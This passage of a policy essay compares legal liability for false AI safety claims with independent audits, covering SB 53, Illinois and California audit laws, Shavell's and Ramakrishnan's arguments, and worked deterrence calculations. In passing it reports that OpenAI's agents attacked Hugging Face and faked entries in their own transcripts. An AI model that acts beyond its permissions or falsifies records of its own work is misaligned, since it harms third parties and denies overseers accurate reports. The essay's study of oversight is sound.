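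The change affects the calculation whatever its motive. The old pledge made G very large, which created the pressure Holden Karnofsky described to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. Without the pledge, an unwelcome finding hurts the company less, so it has less to gain by shading the result, and a much smaller penalty is enough to keep it honest. In the extreme case, where a framework requires nothing when a model crosses a threshold, G is close to zero and even SB 53's fine would be enough. The developer would then report truthfully that its model was dangerous, but would have made no commitment to act on that finding.

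## What can independent checking do that liability cannot?

An honest developer can be wrong about its own model, and fear of punishment will not reveal the mistake. People want a checker to catch lies and honest mistakes, find dangers that nobody looked for, act before a model's release, and give outsiders grounds for confidence. Liability for false statements can help a good deal with lies, a little with honest mistakes, and very little with the other three.

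### Five jobs for a check

Liability gives a developer a reason not to lie, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over the records that prove a lie. But somebody has to suspect the lie first. An auditor who compares every published score with its log can find a false score without suspecting one beforehand.

Honest mistakes are harder for courts to deal with. SB 53 encourages careful testing, but its good-faith exception excuses reasonable mistakes, which an independent reviewer can still find. For example, METR corrected OpenAI's explanation of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face. No penalty would have prompted this correction, because OpenAI did not know its explanation was wrong.

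A ban on false statements does not cover dangers that no statement mentions. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help with pathogens and hacking, and publishes accurate scores for both. The model then turns out to be good at persuading bank staff to hand over passwords, which nobody tested. The developer has said nothing false. An outsider with access might have tested for this, but only if she could choose her own tests. Outsiders do not always have that freedom. METR's terms for studying the Hugging Face attack, for example, did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

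Courts also act late. A prosecutor could ask a judge to stop a release, but would need evidence, which usually comes from an investigation that gives the developer months to respond. A checker working alongside the developer sees the results while the release is still undecided, but can only warn people unless a law or contract lets her delay it. An annual check may also come too late, since releases can be two months apart, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) and Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) were.

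Finally, independent checking can give outsiders a reason to believe what the developer says. Suppose that 10 of 100 reassuring safety statements are false, some by design and some by mistake. If lawsuits expose only 1% of the false ones, a statement that hasn't led to a successful lawsuit is 90.1% likely to be true, compared with 90% before. If a checker examines all 100, catches nine of the ten false ones and wrongly rejects none, a statement that passes is 98.9% likely to be true. Passing the check is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of a successful lawsuit, unless the developer controls what the checker sees, as Vale did with the auditors of its dams.

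### Shavell's four conditions

The legal economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether lawsuits after an accident work better than safety rules set beforehand. He was writing about liability for harm, so each condition needs adjusting for penalties on false statements.

Liability has the advantage when the people running an activity understand its risks better than officials do, because it leaves the precautions to them. Frontier developers know more about their models than any official, but partly because they have more access. A checker with the same model and logs would close some of the gap. Outsiders may also know more than the developer about weapons, which is why Anthropic hired specialists to judge Mythos 5.1.

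**Ability to pay.** Liability deters a company less when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Penalties for false statements are less limited by this than lawsuits over harm, because a penalty of a few billion dollars could outweigh the gain from many lies, and the largest developers could pay it. A small frontier developer might not be able to.

**Escape from suit.** Some harms never lead to a lawsuit because nobody can trace them to their source. The victims of a cyberattack may not know which model the attacker used, and the readers of a false system card may never learn that it was false. Both kinds of liability do worst on this condition. Dyck and colleagues estimate that even ordinary corporate fraud is detected about one time in three.

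Liability can cost less to administer than regulation because courts look only at the cases that reach them. Shavell (2012) showed this in a simple model of the negligence rule, under which people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. Courts can therefore also examine each case in more detail than inspectors can. The saving is large for driving, where regulators would otherwise have to watch millions of people, but small for frontier AI, where studies of safety frameworks found only twelve companies to compare.

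Knowledge and cost therefore favour liability, though less strongly than usual, while the other two conditions favour control in advance. Shavell concluded that society should leave typical accidents mainly to liability but directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI looks more like those hazardous activities. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that neither method alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. These are theoretical results about accidents, so they support using both methods for AI but don't establish how much of each it needs.

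### The case for relying on liability alone

The best argument for relying on liability without independent checkers is about scarce experts and secrecy more than money. Very few specialists can judge whether a model could replace a world-leading biologist, and developers already employ or pay many of them. Requiring an independent panel for every release would either delay releases or turn the panels into a formality. Under liability, courts would need experts only for the few statements that somebody disputes.

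Secrecy is an even stronger argument for liability. A checker who tests for help with weapons needs the weapon scenarios and the model with its refusals removed. Each organisation that receives them gives spies another place to steal them from, and a small nonprofit is probably easier to break into than a frontier developer. Under liability alone, the scenarios and the model stay where they are unless there is a lawsuit, and then a judge can restrict who sees them.

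Liability also leaves developers free to change their methods. Anthropic used this as one of its arguments in 2025 for disclosure rather than mandatory tests. A developer can adopt a better elicitation method the week it is discovered, without asking an official to amend a protocol. An approved method can also give misleading results. If a regulator had required something like ARC Prize's Standard harness to test for a dangerous ability, every developer would have had to report a figure like Astra's 62.7%, even if a better harness gave 99.9%.

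An independent check can even make it harder to penalize a developer for false statements. If an auditor has approved a system card, the developer has a much better argument that its statements were "reasonable under the circumstances", so a careless audit could help a developer avoid liability for its own carelessness.

Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. Lawsuits need expert witnesses, who come from the same small pool as checkers. Money isn't much of an obstacle either, judging by METR's small team and few days on site after the Hugging Face attack, although a full audit of a developer would cost far more. The arguments about secrecy and changing methods are stronger, but they mainly limit how a checker should work. For example, an examiner could work in the developer's building and on its computers.

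### Ramakrishnan's argument that liability can backfire

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan makes a stronger objection to relying on liability. Most of the article defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits against AI developers, and in 2024 he argued that tort law, under which victims sue for harm, was the best way to regulate AI. But he now thinks that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

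He starts from the fact that society depends on developers to discover what their models can do, because they have the models and the expertise. If a test reveals a danger and an accident follows, the victims' lawyers can use the result to show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A self-interested company therefore has a reason not to run such tests, follow up worrying results, or publish them. Drug and car makers have the same incentive, but regulators can require them to test or report. AI developers face much less of this pressure.

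In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will use its model in a serious attack. If it has never tested for this danger, it expects a 30% chance of losing the resulting lawsuit and paying $5 billion, an average cost of $15 million. If it tests, finds the danger and releases the model unchanged, it faces an 80% chance of paying $10 billion after an attack, an average cost of $80 million. Safeguards that cut the chance of an attack to 0.1% would reduce the average cost to $1.5 million, if the chance of losing and the damages returned to their original levels. Before the cost of the safeguards, testing and fixing the problem would therefore save the company $13.5 million compared with not testing. If the safeguards cost more than that, a company that cares only about money does better not to test. By the earlier estimate, a two-week delay would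 cost $258 million.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a company can also use careful testing to prove that it took reasonable care, and that developers are not driven only by self-interest. His evidence that liability can discourage testing comes from literature on toxic substances and dangerous products, and he does not measure the size of the effect in AI. He thinks stricter liability would not solve the problem, because a bad test result would still help victims prove what caused their injuries.

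Penalties for false statements give developers a reason to test before making safety claims. Under SB 53, a bad test result exposes a developer to a fine only if the developer then says something misleading, and a developer that makes a claim without testing will struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. But developers also face tort liability. A system card that honestly reports a danger protects its developer under SB 53, yet it becomes the victims' best evidence in a lawsuit after an attack. Tort law can therefore discourage developers from looking for dangers, and a ban on false statements doesn't penalize them for not looking, as long as they claim no more than they know.

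Tort suits have also made information public. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replied by citing its published safety scorecard as evidence that the model, GPT-4o, had passed its tests. A favourable safety statement can thus be worth money in court, which increases G, the gain from lying.

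The other half of Ramakrishnan's objection concerns disasters too large to pay for. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses between three sets of safeguards against a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The last two columns apply his numbers to a rule that makes the developer liable for any harm, whether or not it was careless.

| Safeguards | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Average total cost to the developer | Average total cost to society |
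|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic safeguards because it can never lose more than $5 billion, although society would be much better off with the comprehensive ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give better incentives, since a careful developer might owe nothing, but on his own numbers the improvement is limited. If courts required only the advanced safeguards, the developer would pay $50 million for them to avoid an average cost of $60 million. If courts required the comprehensive ones, it would still do better to buy the basic set and risk bankruptcy.

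A company that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit has little left to protect, so it may release something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying among companies already racing to build superhuman AI.

He considers some legislative fixes, including making developers pay extra damages after a harm if they had not employed credible independent investigators, but he doubts that these would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, and must empower independent parties, private or governmental, to make sure they do so properly before anyone is hurt.

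### Ways to combine the two

Checks and penalties strengthen each other, and legislators could join them in several ways.

The most direct way to strengthen liability is to make named officers sign the company's safety statements. Since 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed US company have had to certify its financial reports, and knowingly signing a false one can mean prison. A similar certificate for a system card would make the executive in the earlier example, who gained from a lie while her shareholders bore the cost, personally liable. She would probably ask the heads of her testing teams to sign for their own parts, creating a record of who knew what. The certificate would have to include a specific claim, such as that no set-up the company tried gave a higher score, because she could sign a vague one with little risk.

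A signature is of little use if nobody can check what it certifies. Developers could be required to keep the logs, settings, graders' sheets and abandoned runs behind each published result, along with a copy of the exact model they tested. To guard against later editing, the developer could send an outsider a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the test. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and it reveals nothing about the contents. It would not have exposed the entries that OpenAI's agents faked in their own transcripts, because the agents faked them before anyone could take a fingerprint. A second record, such as the bill for computing time, would help detect such entries.

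With good records, officials would not need to examine everything. Take the estimate that a two-week delay would cost Anthropic $258 million, and suppose that a liar otherwise has a 1% chance of punishment. The penalty would have to exceed about $26 billion to deter the lie. Now suppose that an official draws one system card in ten by lot after publication, and that a checker with full access can prove nine lies in ten. The chance of punishment becomes

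p = 0.1 × 0.9 + (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) × 0.01 ≈ 9.9%.

The penalty needed falls to about $2.6 billion, a tenth of what it was. Checking individual claims at random would catch repeat offenders more often. If each claim had a 10% chance of being checked, a developer that had skewed five results in one card would face a 41% chance that at least one of them was checked (1 − 0.9⁵).

The spot check multiplies the average penalty for lying, so it adds little deterrence when the fine is small. Under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, it raises the average cost of the lie from $10,000 to $99,000, while the gain is still $258 million. Even if detection were certain, the fine would be too small to deter the lie.

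Checking before release changes the sum more, because a developer caught in time loses the gain as well as paying the penalty. Honesty then pays when

pF > (1 − p)G.

If a checker examined every model before release and caught nine lies in ten, a penalty of about $29 million would be enough to deter lying. A legislature might plausibly enact a penalty of that size, but someone would still have to examine every model.

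Rewards for whistleblowers are a cheaper way to raise p. Illinois and California protect employees who report but pay them nothing, and Illinois puts its fines into a fund for the Attorney General's projects. Offering employees a share of the fines would not help much at present. Thirty per cent of the Illinois maximum of $3 million is $900,000, which may not tempt an engineer to end her career at a frontier developer, whereas the same share of a $2.6 billion penalty would be $780 million.

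Legislators could also put the burden of proof on the developer by extending the duty of substantiation from advertising to system cards. If the logs were missing, the developer would lose the case. The law would need to list clearly which records to keep, or a company with untidy records would be held liable even though it had told the truth.

Finally, auditors need to face penalties for bad reports, because an auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to report favourably. Ramakrishnan notes that testing organisations depend on developers for access, and that former employees of developers founded and staff many of them and may still own shares in their old companies. Liability for false or careless reports would help counter these pressures. It would also make auditing less attractive when there are few auditors, so a sensible rule would exempt those who followed good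 practice but turned out to be wrong.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would protect a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify through an agreement with a federal agency, and a false statement in the certificate confirming that agreement would violate the act. Victims would lose the right to sue over mere carelessness in exchange for documents the developer wrote itself.

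### Where independent checking stands

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system for checking frontier developers' claims using secure access to their unpublished information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system. They recommend this level as the baseline for all frontier AI.
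- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company.

So even the audit they want in the near term would depend partly on the developer's honesty, which is a good reason to keep penalties for lying to auditors. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected US accounting firms since the Enron scandal, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

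Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, so they would gain from the plan. Ramakrishnan is also a contributor, so the plan and his article are not independent endorsements of auditing. But the contributors also include Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours much stricter liability and whom Ramakrishnan's article criticises at length.

Illinois will be the first state to require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a broader shift away from relying only on developers' own documents. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary,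 including unredacted versions of what the developer published under the act. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans materially false statements, so on a plain reading the auditor must consider whether the developer's claims about catastrophic risk were true. The developer could also be liable for lying to its auditor about those risks, because the ban, like California's, is not limited to public statements.

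The audit is weaker than it sounds. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework, however undemanding that is. The developer may stop the auditor from taking notes or keeping copies, so the auditor may have almost no records to give a prosecutor two years later. Even the Attorney General is entitled only to a redacted report. The fine for skipping an audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is a few minutes' revenue for Anthropic.

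California has started by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 establishes how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the act without registering. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, may not seek a job with the client during the audit, and must give the client a signed statement that they followed the act. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can strike an offending auditor off the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Neither account mentions a duty on frontier developers to hire an auditor.

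No such law backs the developers' own promises. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators who would work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could do the two jobs an annual auditor is worst placed to do, which are noticing unexpected dangers and raising them before release. How well they do so will depend on what the companies let them see and publish.

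On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

| Arrangement | Status | Penalty for a developer's false statement | Penalty for a bad checker |
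|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Required from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None in the act |
| California register of auditors | Due by 1 January 2029 | None of its own, though SB 53 applies | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised in September 2026 | None of its own | None |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | None of its own | None |

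A company could still be liable under general law for a false claim about either voluntary scheme. The FTC has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. A signatory that told customers it followed the accord while ignoring it would risk a similar case, and if it were publicly listed, its shareholders could also sue.
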